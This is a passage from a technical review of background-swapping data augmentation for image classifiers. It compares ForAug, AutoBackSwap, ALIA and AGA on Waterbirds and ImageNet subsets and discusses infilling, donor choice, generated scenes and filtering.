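Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, works out how much damage to the object a classifier can tolerate, using a simplified linear model. The model has two equally common labels. A "core" feature, which stands for the object, points to the right label with probability p. One or more shortcuts, such as the background, each point to it with some probability ρ. An edit replaces a shortcut with a coin flip, as a random background swap does. A fraction δ of the edits go wrong and reverse the core feature while keeping the label, as if a swap had turned a cow into something that looks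 like a camel and still called it a cow. With unlimited data, the classifier gets every combination of shortcuts right, provided the core is intact, as long as δ stays below

δ* = (p − σ(R)) / (2p − 1)

where R is the sum of log(ρ/(1 − ρ)) over the shortcuts that no edit changes, and σ(R) = 1/(1 + e^(−R)).

Suppose the object indicates the right label 90% of the time. If the background is the only shortcut and every training image has a random one, then R is 0 and σ(R) is 0.5, so the tolerance is 50%. If the images also contain a second shortcut that nobody edits, such as a caption in the corner that matches the label 80% of the time, the tolerance drops to (0.9 − 0.8)/0.8, or 12.5%. Damaged objects are therefore much more harmful when another shortcut remains in the images.

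The result is worse if the object and the remaining shortcut always agree with the label in the training data and training continues until the classifier fits every example. A single bad edit can then make the classifier ignore the object. In one of Alavi's simulations, one bad edit among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps, when the classifier fitted that edit. Penalising large weights restored some tolerance to bad edits. Real masking errors are milder, because removing a cow's legs weakens the evidence for "cow" without adding evidence for "camel". The exact thresholds therefore don't carry over to photographs.

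### How to fill the hole

The results of the two sets of experiments seem to conflict on infilling. In ForAug's step-by-step table, replacing unaltered donor photographs with infilled backgrounds adds 25.7 points, more than any other change. But when Roder and Schweighofer compared six ways of filling the hole on Waterbirds, the choice changed worst-group accuracy by only about 2 points and average accuracy by about 1.

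AOT-GAN, a network that generates the missing part of an image, is the default method for filling the hole in the background, and it gave the best results. Three much simpler methods came close to it and to each other: filling the hole with random patches of the remaining background, with its scrambled pixels, or with its average colour. Filling it with a fixed mid-grey or random noise gave the worst results.

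Nauen and colleagues found little difference between infilling models either. On TinyImageNet, switching from LaMa to the slower Attentive Eraser raised ViT-Ti's accuracy by 1.1 points and lowered ViT-S's by 0.5, both within the spread of repeated runs. They also tested how strictly to discard donor backgrounds that are mostly infilling, since both models fill such large holes with little more than repetitive texture. Accuracy changed by at most half a point whether they kept every background that was not entirely infilled or only those up to 80% or 60% infilled.

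The results probably differ because removing the donor's own object matters a great deal, while how the hole is filled matters little. This is an inference, because neither team ran the other's comparison. Roder and Schweighofer never left the donor's bird in the scene, whereas the 25.7 points come from removing the donor's object.

If a picture shows both a pasted cow and the original camel, the network has to learn which one the label refers to. It can do that by looking for signs of pasting, such as cut edges, but these don't help on ordinary photographs. A hole left by removing the camel doesn't cause this confusion. Its shape may hint at the donor's class, but that class is unrelated to the label when donors are random. A crude fill becomes a clue only if it appears more often with one class than another, as may have happened with the flat skin in the early version of CAMEO.

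### Which donor to use

The next table shows how accuracy on ordinary photographs, in percent, depends on which of ForAug's three sources the donor backgrounds come from.

| Donor background | ViT-Ti, TinyImageNet | ViT-S, TinyImageNet | ViT-S, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 66.1 | 68.3 | 79.1 |
| The object's own scene | 67.2 | 69.9 | not tested |
| Same class | 70.0 | 75.5 | 80.7 |
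| All classes | 70.1 | 77.5 | 81.4 |

Using the object's own scene as the background changes only the object's size and position, so the link between object and background stays intact. This adds 1.6 points for ViT-S on TinyImageNet, and using backgrounds from other images of the same class adds another 5.6. Those backgrounds still predict the label, so the 5.6 points must come from the greater variety of pictures.

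Drawing donors from all classes adds 2.0 more points for ViT-S and almost nothing for ViT-Ti. The gain probably comes from a greater variety of backgrounds. TinyImageNet has only 500 pictures per class, so drawing from all 200 classes makes roughly 200 times as many backgrounds available for each object, and a larger network seems better able to use them. This is also the only step that breaks the link between class and background, but that probably doesn't explain the gain. The test photographs have their usual backgrounds, so a network that stops using them should, if anything, lose a little accuracy.

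Roder and Schweighofer also tested three rules for choosing a donor, all of which ignore the class of the pasted bird. One rule picks land or water with equal probability and then a scene of that kind, which requires scene labels. AutoBackSwap's usual rule picks one of the two bird classes with equal probability and then a background from that class. The simplest rule draws from all backgrounds at random. These are the results on Waterbirds, in percent.

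| Rule | Worst group, rare groups included | Average, rare groups included | Worst group, rare groups removed | Average, rare groups removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene type first | 93.8 | 95.5 | 92.2 | 95.1 |
| Bird class first | 93.0 | 95.0 | 92.2 | 95.1 |
| All backgrounds at random | 93.1 | 95.6 | 91.7 | 95.1 |

The differences are no larger than the usual variation between runs. This is expected, because each rule makes landbirds and waterbirds equally likely to end up on water. The rules differ only in how common water is overall. With the rare groups included, choosing the class first puts about half of the birds on water, while drawing at random puts about 26% there. So scenes don't need labels, and even an uneven mix of backgrounds works as long as both kinds of bird get the same mix.

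### Size, position and edges

Varying the object's size adds 11.4 points in ForAug's step-by-step table, but a separate test on TinyImageNet suggests a much smaller effect. In that test, Nauen and colleagues compared ForAug's usual range of sizes with a narrower one, within 30% of the average of the pasted and removed objects' original sizes.

If a cow filled 40% of its own photograph and the object removed from the donor filled 10%, the narrower range lets the cow fill 17.5% to 32.5% of the new picture, and the wider range lets it fill 7% to 52%. Using the wider range raised accuracy by 0.9 points for ViT-Ti and 1.2 for ViT-S. The same kind of change raised accuracy about ten times as much in the step-by-step table, which used a different dataset and began with crude copy-and-paste. Either difference could explain the larger gain.

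Position matters less for accuracy on ordinary images. Nauen and colleagues tried five ways of placing the object, from mostly near the borders to mostly near the centre. On ordinary TinyImageNet photographs, ViT-S scored 72.3% when objects were spread evenly and 71.3% to 71.5% with the other four placements, compared with 68.9% without ForAug. Placement made a larger difference on recombined test images with objects near the borders, where a network trained on centred objects scored 77.2% and one trained on evenly spread objects scored 79.5%.

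Cropping the background before pasting in the object keeps the whole object in view, while cropping the finished picture can cut part of it off. Cropping afterwards raised ViT-S's accuracy by 0.5 points and lowered ViT-Ti's by 0.4.

Blurring the cut edges never improved accuracy on TinyImageNet, and a stronger blur lowered it by 0.2 to 1.3 points. On ImageNet, blurring added 0.2 points with same-class donors and 0.1 in the step-by-step table. The cut edges probably do little harm because pasted objects of every class have them, so a network can't use them to tell a cow from a camel. It could still use them to tell pasted pictures from ordinary ones and treat the two differently.

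### How many original photographs to keep

Nauen and colleagues tested several ways of mixing original photographs with swapped ones on TinyImageNet, using same-class donors. The figures are again percent accuracy on ordinary photographs.

| Share of original photographs | ViT-Ti | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| All original (ordinary training) | 66.1 | 68.3 |
| None | 67.2 | 72.9 |
| 20% throughout | 69.8 | 75.0 |
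| 33% throughout | 69.5 | 75.2 |
| 50% throughout | 70.3 | 74.2 |
| Rising steadily during training | 70.1 | 74.9 |
| Falling steadily during training | 67.6 | 73.2 |
| Rising along a cosine curve | 71.3 | 75.7 |

Keeping a constant share of original images in training, anywhere from 20% to 50%, adds about 1 to 3 points. Timing matters at least as much. A steadily rising share and a steadily falling one should give the network about the same number of originals overall, but the falling share is hardly better than using no originals. The network apparently needs to finish training on the kind of image it will later classify.

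On ImageNet, including the original images matters far more. Adding them to the swapped images raised ViT-S's accuracy from 68.7% to 81.2%, so swapped images seem to do no lasting harm to ordinary accuracy. Xiao and colleagues saw a similar loss after training on Mixed-Rand alone, probably mostly because intact photographs were left out.

On TinyImageNet, however, ViT-S scored 4.6 points higher when trained only on swapped images than with ordinary training. TinyImageNet has only 100,000 photographs, so the variety added by swapping may outweigh the loss of intact pictures. The donor backgrounds also came from the object's own class, so the background still predicted the label.

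In Alavi's model, training on a mix of original and background-swapped images reduces a classifier's reliance on the shortcut but does not remove it. With a single shortcut and unlimited data, the shortcut's weight is proportional to log(ρ/(1 − ρ)), where ρ is now the share of all training images in which the shortcut matches the label. If the ground matches the animal in 95% of cow and camel photographs, the logarithm is 2.94. Giving half the images random backgrounds lowers the match to 72.5% and the logarithm to 0.97, so about a third of the reliance remains. Giving nine in ten images random backgrounds lowers the logarithm to 0.18.

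In the model, the proportions of the different kinds of examples no longer matter when the object always identifies the class and training continues until the classifier fits every example. Only which kinds are in the training set matters then, and a few swapped images can remove the shortcut as completely as many. Real training on photographs lies between these cases. Neither Nauen and colleagues nor Roder and Schweighofer measured how reliance on backgrounds changes with the share of originals, and AutoBackSwap uses no originals. This probably works because its classifiers start from networks that have already learned from intact ImageNet photographs.

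### Combining swaps with MixUp and CutMix

Roder and Schweighofer expected that adding MixUp, CutMix and colour changes to ordinary training would help, but accuracy fell on most of their tests, including Waterbirds without the rare groups.

| Test | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, with MixUp, CutMix and colour changes | Average, ordinary | Average, with MixUp, CutMix and colour changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
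| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 74.9 | 74.3 | 93.6 | 87.4 |
| Waterbirds without rare groups, ResNet-50 | 33.4 | 15.9 | 68.4 | 61.5 |
| Waterbirds, vision transformer | 63.1 | 66.0 | 90.1 | 90.8 |
| Waterbirds without rare groups, vision transformer | 21.4 | 19.4 | 62.5 | 60.2 |
| Spurious Vehicles, ResNet-50 | 9.5 | 2.1 | 37.9 | 11.8 |

On the six Spawrious tasks, worst-group accuracy fell by 22 to 58 points. The vision transformer on Waterbirds is the exception, since its changes are within the variation between runs.

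The drop in accuracy probably came from the network following the scenes rather than becoming worse at recognising objects in general. On Spurious Vehicles, guessing among the four classes would get about 25% right, and using only the scene would get everything wrong. With the added augmentations, accuracy averaged 11.8%, well below guessing, so the network must have been following the scenes. On Waterbirds, Roder and Schweighofer also found that accuracy on held-out photographs with the usual backgrounds was about the same with and without the augmentations.

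CutMix may cause some of this through its labels, which it mixes in proportion to area. If a rectangle from a waterbird photograph covers 30% of the combined picture, the label is 30% "waterbird", even if the rectangle contains only water. The network then learns to associate water alone with that label. Nobody has tested this explanation.

Adding ForAug to recipes that already use MixUp and CutMix lowered ImageNet accuracy by at most 0.1 points. When Nauen and colleagues replaced CutMix with ForAug on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy rose by 1.4 to 2.8 points in four networks.

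These findings are compatible because the experiments differ in both training and testing. Roder and Schweighofer added MixUp and CutMix to training in which the backgrounds still predicted the class, whereas Nauen and colleagues added background swaps to recipes that already included MixUp and CutMix. After a swap, a CutMix rectangle that contains only background shows scenery from a random class, so on average it shouldn't teach the network anything about the label. Roder and Schweighofer's tests also penalize relying on the background, while ForAug's stacking results are accuracies on ordinary photographs, where relying on it usually helps.

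The strength of the misleading link between background and class may also matter. In Spurious Vehicles, four classes share four kinds of scene, and the scene always narrows the choice to two classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of which share the same scenery. Nauen and colleagues' results without ForAug suggest that strong augmentation does less harm on ImageNet. Their base-size transformer's accuracy fell 24.2 points when medium-sized objects moved from their own backgrounds to random ones. With a recipe that adds MixUp and RandAugment, it fell 25.0 points, but accuracy on the random backgrounds was 39.0%, up from 27.3%. Both recipes include CutMix, so we can't tell from this comparison what CutMix does.

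## Backgrounds made by image generators

ForAug and AutoBackSwap reuse backgrounds from the training photographs, so they can put a cow on snow only if some training photograph shows snow. An image generator can create a snowfield, a flooded street or a forest at dusk from a written description, even if those photographs show nothing similar. This could help a classifier that will be used on such scenes, provided that the generated scenes resemble real ones and the object stays intact.

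### Painting around an object or pasting it onto a new scene

One approach keeps the object in place and repaints everything else, as ObjectCompose does to make test images. A diffusion model builds the new scene by removing noise in many steps. To protect the object, the program can put the object's own pixels back after each step, with as much noise as the rest of the picture has at that point. With m for the mask and z_t for the picture at noise level t, each step then ends with

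z_t = m·z_t(photograph) + (1 − m)·z_t(generated)

Because the object is present at every step, the generator can match the background's light, shadows and perspective to it. But many of these models work on a compressed version of the picture, in which each cell represents a block of pixels. A cell on the edge of a cow covers both hide and grass, so the cow's outline can change. Rahat, Hossain and colleagues (2024) found in *Data Augmentation for Image Classification using Generative AI* that inpainting could damage the object itself. In one repainted picture of a prairie chicken, the coloured ring that identifies the bird was in the wrong place.

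The other approach generates a scene without the object and pastes the real cutout on top, as in an ordinary background swap. The object's pixels stay unchanged and the scene has no hole to fill, but the scene's lighting and scale may not suit the object. Generators that control shape, texture and background separately can also vary the object itself.

### Editing whole photographs by prompt

An early method, ALIA, edits the whole photograph with a text prompt, without a mask to protect the object. *Diversify Your Vision Datasets with Automatic Diffusion-Based Augmentation* (Dunlap, Umino and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for tasks with few training photographs, such as identifying rare animals. A captioning model describes the training photographs, and a language model condenses the captions into a short list of settings, such as a grassy field or a forest at night. An editing model then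 redraws each photograph to match a setting, and two filters discard failed edits. The classifier trains on the original photographs and the remaining edits.

The experiments covered 6,052 camera-trap photographs, 4,994 photographs of 200 bird species (the CUB collection) and a reduced version of Waterbirds with 1,139 birds, each in a matching scene. ALIA made two edits of every photograph. After filtering, the researchers kept 2,224 edits for the camera traps, 1,000 for CUB and 839 for Waterbirds, to match the size of a set of extra real photographs. As the standard of comparison, they added those real photographs instead of the edits.

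On Waterbirds, ALIA raised class-balanced accuracy by 7% compared with other augmentation methods, according to *A Survey on Data Augmentation in Large Model Era* (2024), but adding 839 real photographs gave better overall accuracy. The real photographs had an advantage because they all showed landbirds on water or waterbirds on land, the two combinations missing from training. A plain background swap could have produced the same combinations, since the training set already had both kinds of scene. ALIA takes its list of settings from captions of the training photographs, so its edits mostly show familiar kinds of scene. The Waterbirds result is therefore weak evidence about the value of scenes that the training set lacks.

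The CUB result changed after publication. A user found a bug in how the code saved trained networks, and Dunlap and colleagues reran their experiments. They reported on the project's code page that traditional augmentation beat ALIA on CUB. In the revised paper's abstract, they still claim that ALIA outperforms traditional augmentation on fine-grained tasks in general, but the correction is more reliable for CUB.

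ALIA writes its prompts once and doesn't revise them based on the generated images or the classifier's mistakes. *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models* (2024) proposes a method that uses such feedback and reports that the method outperforms ALIA with less data.

### Real animals on scenes from a language model

Rahat and colleagues call their method AGA (Automated Generative Data Augmentation). A detector finds the object from a broad class name such as "bird", and a segmentation model traces its outline. A program describes a new scene by combining one of 3 instructions, one of 18 settings and one of 13 times of day or seasons, which allows 702 combinations. The language model Llama 2 expands the combination into a caption, and the image generator Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) turns the caption into an image. AGA then flips, rotates or resizes the cutout object and pastes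 it onto the new scene.

The researchers tested AGA on ten ImageNet classes of birds, turtles, snakes and arachnids, with 13,046 training photographs and 500 test photographs. They trained ResNets from scratch on the photographs alone, or on the photographs plus up to ten times as many generated images (about 130,000). Accuracy rose quickly up to three generated images per photograph and slowly after that. In earlier work by Azizi and colleagues, which generated whole images, a ResNet-50 got worse once generated images outnumbered real ones by more than four to one. Accuracy with AGA showed no such decline, perhaps because the objects in its images come from real photographs.

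The table shows accuracy in percent, without and with generated images.

| Network | Ordinary photographs | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 88.8 → 93.4 | 78.4 → 89.2 | 33.5 → 47.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 86.8 → 94.6 | 81.4 → 85.3 | 27.8 → 50.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 78.4 → 93.6 | 65.7 → 89.2 | 28.8 → 46.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 81.6 → 93.8 | 72.6 → 88.2 | 28.0 → 46.6 |

Rahat and colleagues report that the largest gain on ordinary photographs is 15.6 points, but the two accuracies for ResNet-101 differ by 15.2. The 23.5-point gain on ImageNet-V2, a new set of photographs collected to reproduce ImageNet, comes from 102 test photographs, so it amounts to 24 more correct answers. Neither ImageNet-V2 nor ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings, changes the background while keeping the object the same, so the table doesn't measure reliance on backgrounds.

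The gains are also large because the baselines are weak. Without generated images, ResNet-101 scores 10 points lower than the much smaller ResNet-18, which suggests that it had too little data or too little training. All the networks trained for 100 epochs, so adding two generated images per photograph also tripled the number of training steps, which probably accounts for some of the gain. The researchers often report accuracy at the best epoch on the test photographs, which inflates the figures somewhat.

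Rahat and colleagues use heatmaps to argue that networks trained with AGA rely more on the animal. They also reveal a few pixels at a time, choosing those the heatmap marks as important, and measure how fast the network's confidence in the right class rises. ResNet-101's score on this test rose from 0.115 to 0.443 with AGA. More accurate networks tend to score higher on this test whichever part of the image they rely on, so the result is weak evidence about backgrounds.

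They also compared AGA with ALIA on CUB and the camera-trap photographs, starting from a pretrained ResNet-50. AGA did better on CUB with either one or two generated images per photograph, but on the camera traps it did better only with two. Of these tests, the camera-trap comparison comes closest to testing shifted backgrounds, because the test cameras stand in different places from the training cameras.

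### ForAug and AGA on the same ten classes

Nauen and colleagues compared ForAug with AGA on the same ten classes, using two generated images per photograph for AGA. They write that the AGA paper doesn't specify training settings, but its appendix lists some, including 100 passes and a batch size of 32. AGA's released code has no training scripts for the ten classes, so they trained everything with their own recipe. AGA's training set was three times as large, so they trained on it for 100 passes instead of 300 to keep the number of training steps equal. Both methods replaced CutMix, the baseline. The table gives percent accuracy over three runs and the preprocessing time on an H100 processor.

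| Method | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | ViT-Ti | ViT-S | Preprocessing (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CutMix | 88.5 | 90.2 | 73.6 | 78.9 | none |
| AGA | 88.8 | 89.8 | 75.3 | 80.5 | 99.8 |
| ForAug | 89.9 | 91.7 | 76.4 | 80.9 | 2.5 |

ForAug has the highest accuracy in every column, but the margins are small. The test set has 500 photographs, so the 1.9-point lead for ResNet-50 amounts to about ten photographs and the 0.4-point lead for ViT-S to two. AGA's ViT-S results had a standard deviation of 1.6 points between runs, so the ViT-S lead could easily be due to chance.

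Compared with CutMix at equal training steps, AGA adds 0.3 points for ResNet-18 and about 1.6 points for each of the two transformers, but loses 0.4 for ResNet-50. Rahat and colleagues had reported a clear win over CutMix for ResNet-50. The extra steps may explain the difference, but the new recipe could also be a poor fit for AGA. Their ResNet-50 reached 94.6% with AGA, higher than any network in Nauen and colleagues' table.

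The difference in computing time is much more certain. AGA took about 14 seconds of processor time per generated image. At that rate, making two images for each of ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs would take nearly 10,000 GPU-hours, compared with about 240 for ForAug's preparation. However, using generated scenes doesn't require this much computation. A team could generate a fixed pool of scenes once and paste every object onto a randomly chosen one in each training pass, as ForAug does with recycled scenes.

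This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the backgrounds' source either. AGA gives each object two fixed scenes, and its released code doesn't control position and size, according to Nauen and colleagues. ForAug varies scene, position and size, so it might have beaten AGA even with the same scenes. The test also used only ordinary photographs, so it doesn't measure reliance on backgrounds.

### Whether generated scenes distort the training set

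Nauen and colleagues object to generated scenes because, unlike recombined ones, they change the distribution of backgrounds, P(bg). Write G(bg) for the distribution of scenes that a generator paints. If a share s of the training images have generated scenes, the classifier trains on backgrounds distributed as

(1 − s)·P(bg) + s·G(bg)

With two generated images per photograph, s is two thirds. AGA's prompts do not depend on the class, so its generated scenes break the link between class and background, as random recombination does. The objection therefore holds only if G is a poor substitute for P.

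The most direct evidence on this comes from *When Pretty Isn't Useful* by Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026. They had 13 text-to-image models, released between 2022 and 2025, each generate 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet classes. For each model, they trained a ResNet-50 only on its 100,000 images, then tested it on real photographs and on new images from the same model. Some of their results for prompts containing only the class name are below, in percent.

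| Training images | Accuracy on real photographs | Accuracy on new images from the same generator |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 73.0 | not applicable |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | 45.5 | 79.6 |
| SDXL (2023) | 30.5 | 83.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 (2024) | 39.4 | 92.6 |
| Flux-dev (2024) | 19.3 | 95.5 |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 9.9 | 97.9 |

Newer generators tended to make worse training sets, though the decline wasn't smooth. Their images were easy to tell apart, as the last column shows, but apparently too uniform to teach a network what real photographs look like. Adamkiewicz and colleagues measured this using density, which counts how many generated images fall close to real ones in the feature space of a CLIP model, and coverage, the share of real images with at least one generated image close by. Many of the worst generators had high density and low coverage, which means their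 images crowded into a small part of the real range. SDXL, the generator in AGA, was low on both, which suggests its images had drifted away from real photographs.

Using detailed captions instead of class names raised coverage and accuracy. This supports AGA's approach, which also uses long captions. But Adamkiewicz and colleagues based their captions on the real photographs, a setup they describe as a best case, while AGA's language model is not given any photographs to describe.

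The 30.5% may overstate the harm from AGA's images. Adamkiewicz and colleagues generated the objects as well as the backgrounds and trained without real photographs, whereas AGA pastes real objects and keeps the originals in training. Fine texture was the main weakness of the generated images. Networks that used only depth maps, which record shape without colour or texture, lost less accuracy than networks that used only patches of 9 by 9 pixels. A pasted animal keeps its real fur or feathers, so this weakness affects only the scenery around it.

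One of their experiments shows a flaw that generated scenery would share. They passed real photographs through SDXL's compression step and back, without generating anything, and trained networks on the result. Accuracy on real photographs fell only from 73.0% to 69.7%, but for networks restricted to fine detail it fell from 51.6% to 37.1%. If an animal were pasted onto a generated scene, only the animal would have natural fine detail, and that difference could be a sign of pasting, much like a cut edge. None of these studies tested this. Adamkiewicz and colleagues also noticed that newer models often paint blurred or plain backgrounds behind a centred object, so the newest generator isn't necessarily the best source of scenes. Their evidence is not fully independent of ForAug, since all five of ForAug's authors are among the paper's six.

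Nauen and colleagues object that generated scenes change P(bg), the distribution of backgrounds, but that change is intended. The backgrounds in a training set reflect where people took photographs, which may differ from where the classifier will be used, and recombining existing foregrounds and backgrounds preserves that difference. Adding generated scenes to the original images also removes no real scenes and only makes them a smaller share of the training data.

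Coverage cannot settle this dispute because it counts only real photographs from the collection. A snow scene unlike any of them adds nothing to coverage and lowers density, even if it is useful for training. A fairer comparison would place the same objects, at the same sizes and positions, on either recycled or generated backgrounds, then test the networks on real photographs of places that the training set lacks. Neither Rahat and colleagues nor Nauen and colleagues did this. New scenes may be unnecessary when the aim is only to break a misleading link. With CAMEO's skin photographs, for example, random backgrounds worked as well as realistic skin.

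### How edits go wrong and what filters catch

Image generators have biases that can be mistaken for an effect of the background. Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Dataset Interfaces*, asked Stable Diffusion for photographs of plates in the grass and found that an ImageNet classifier recognised only 2% of them. The generator had made nearly all the plates empty, while ImageNet's plates usually hold food. The researchers then taught the generator a new word for each class from that class's ImageNet photographs. When they used these words in the prompts, accuracy was 90% on ordinary plates, 75% on plates in the grass and 6% on empty plates, so most of the original failures came from the missing food. Pasting a real plate onto a generated lawn avoids this problem, though the lawn can still reflect the generator's biases.

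Generated scenes can also contain one of the classes. If AGA pastes a turtle onto a generated marsh that includes a bird, the picture has two animals and one label. Rahat and colleagues guard against this by forbidding the language model to use class names in its captions, but a generator may still add a bird to a marsh without being asked. Nauen and colleagues use a classifier score to reject backgrounds that reveal the object's class, and this score could screen finished scenes too. Rahat and colleagues also acknowledge that AGA sometimes puts animals in unsuitable places, which may be an advantage when training against background reliance.

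Many filters rely on CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a text. Vendrow and colleagues compare each picture with two captions, one naming the object and one naming the setting, and discard it if either match is poor. In their study, filtering raised the share of pictures in which online workers found the right object and the right setting. *Not Just Pretty Pictures* (2022) shows eight pictures that a similar filter rejected when it was used to select cartoons of dogs. Five resembled photographs, and the other three were cartoons but apparently didn't show a proper dog.

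CLIP catches obvious failures, but it may miss a bird whose markings have changed enough to make it another species. Dunlap and colleagues therefore add a second filter based on a classifier trained on the original photographs. *Advancing Fine-Grained Classification by Structure and Subject Preserving Augmentation* (2024) describes how the filter sets a threshold t_c for each class c, equal to the classifier's average confidence in the right answer on training photographs of that class. The filter discards an edited image if the classifier assigns it to class c with confidence of at least t_c. The edit probably changed too little to be useful if c is the true class, and probably damaged the object if c is a different class.

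The filter allows stronger edits. In one ALIA experiment, doubling the edit strength from 0.3 to 0.6 and raising the weight of the text prompt increased accuracy from 76.1% to 84.9%, because the filter removed many of the bad results. But *Advancing Fine-Grained Classification* points out that when a method doesn't start from a real photograph, the filter removes too many correctly recognised images, even though they aren't near-copies of anything.

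The rule has a more serious problem when the classifier relies on backgrounds. If an edit moves a landbird to a lake and leaves the bird intact, a classifier that has seen only waterbirds on lakes may label it a waterbird with 95% confidence. If its average confidence on real waterbirds is 90%, the filter discards the picture as damaged, although such pictures are the most useful for training. ALIA's gain on Waterbirds suggests that enough useful edits got through, but the filter will tend to remove more of them the more the classifier depends on the scene. Scoring only the object's pixels, cut out before and after the edit, would avoid the problem. Pasting the original cutout into the new scene makes that check unnecessary, leaving only the scene and the quality of the mask to inspect.
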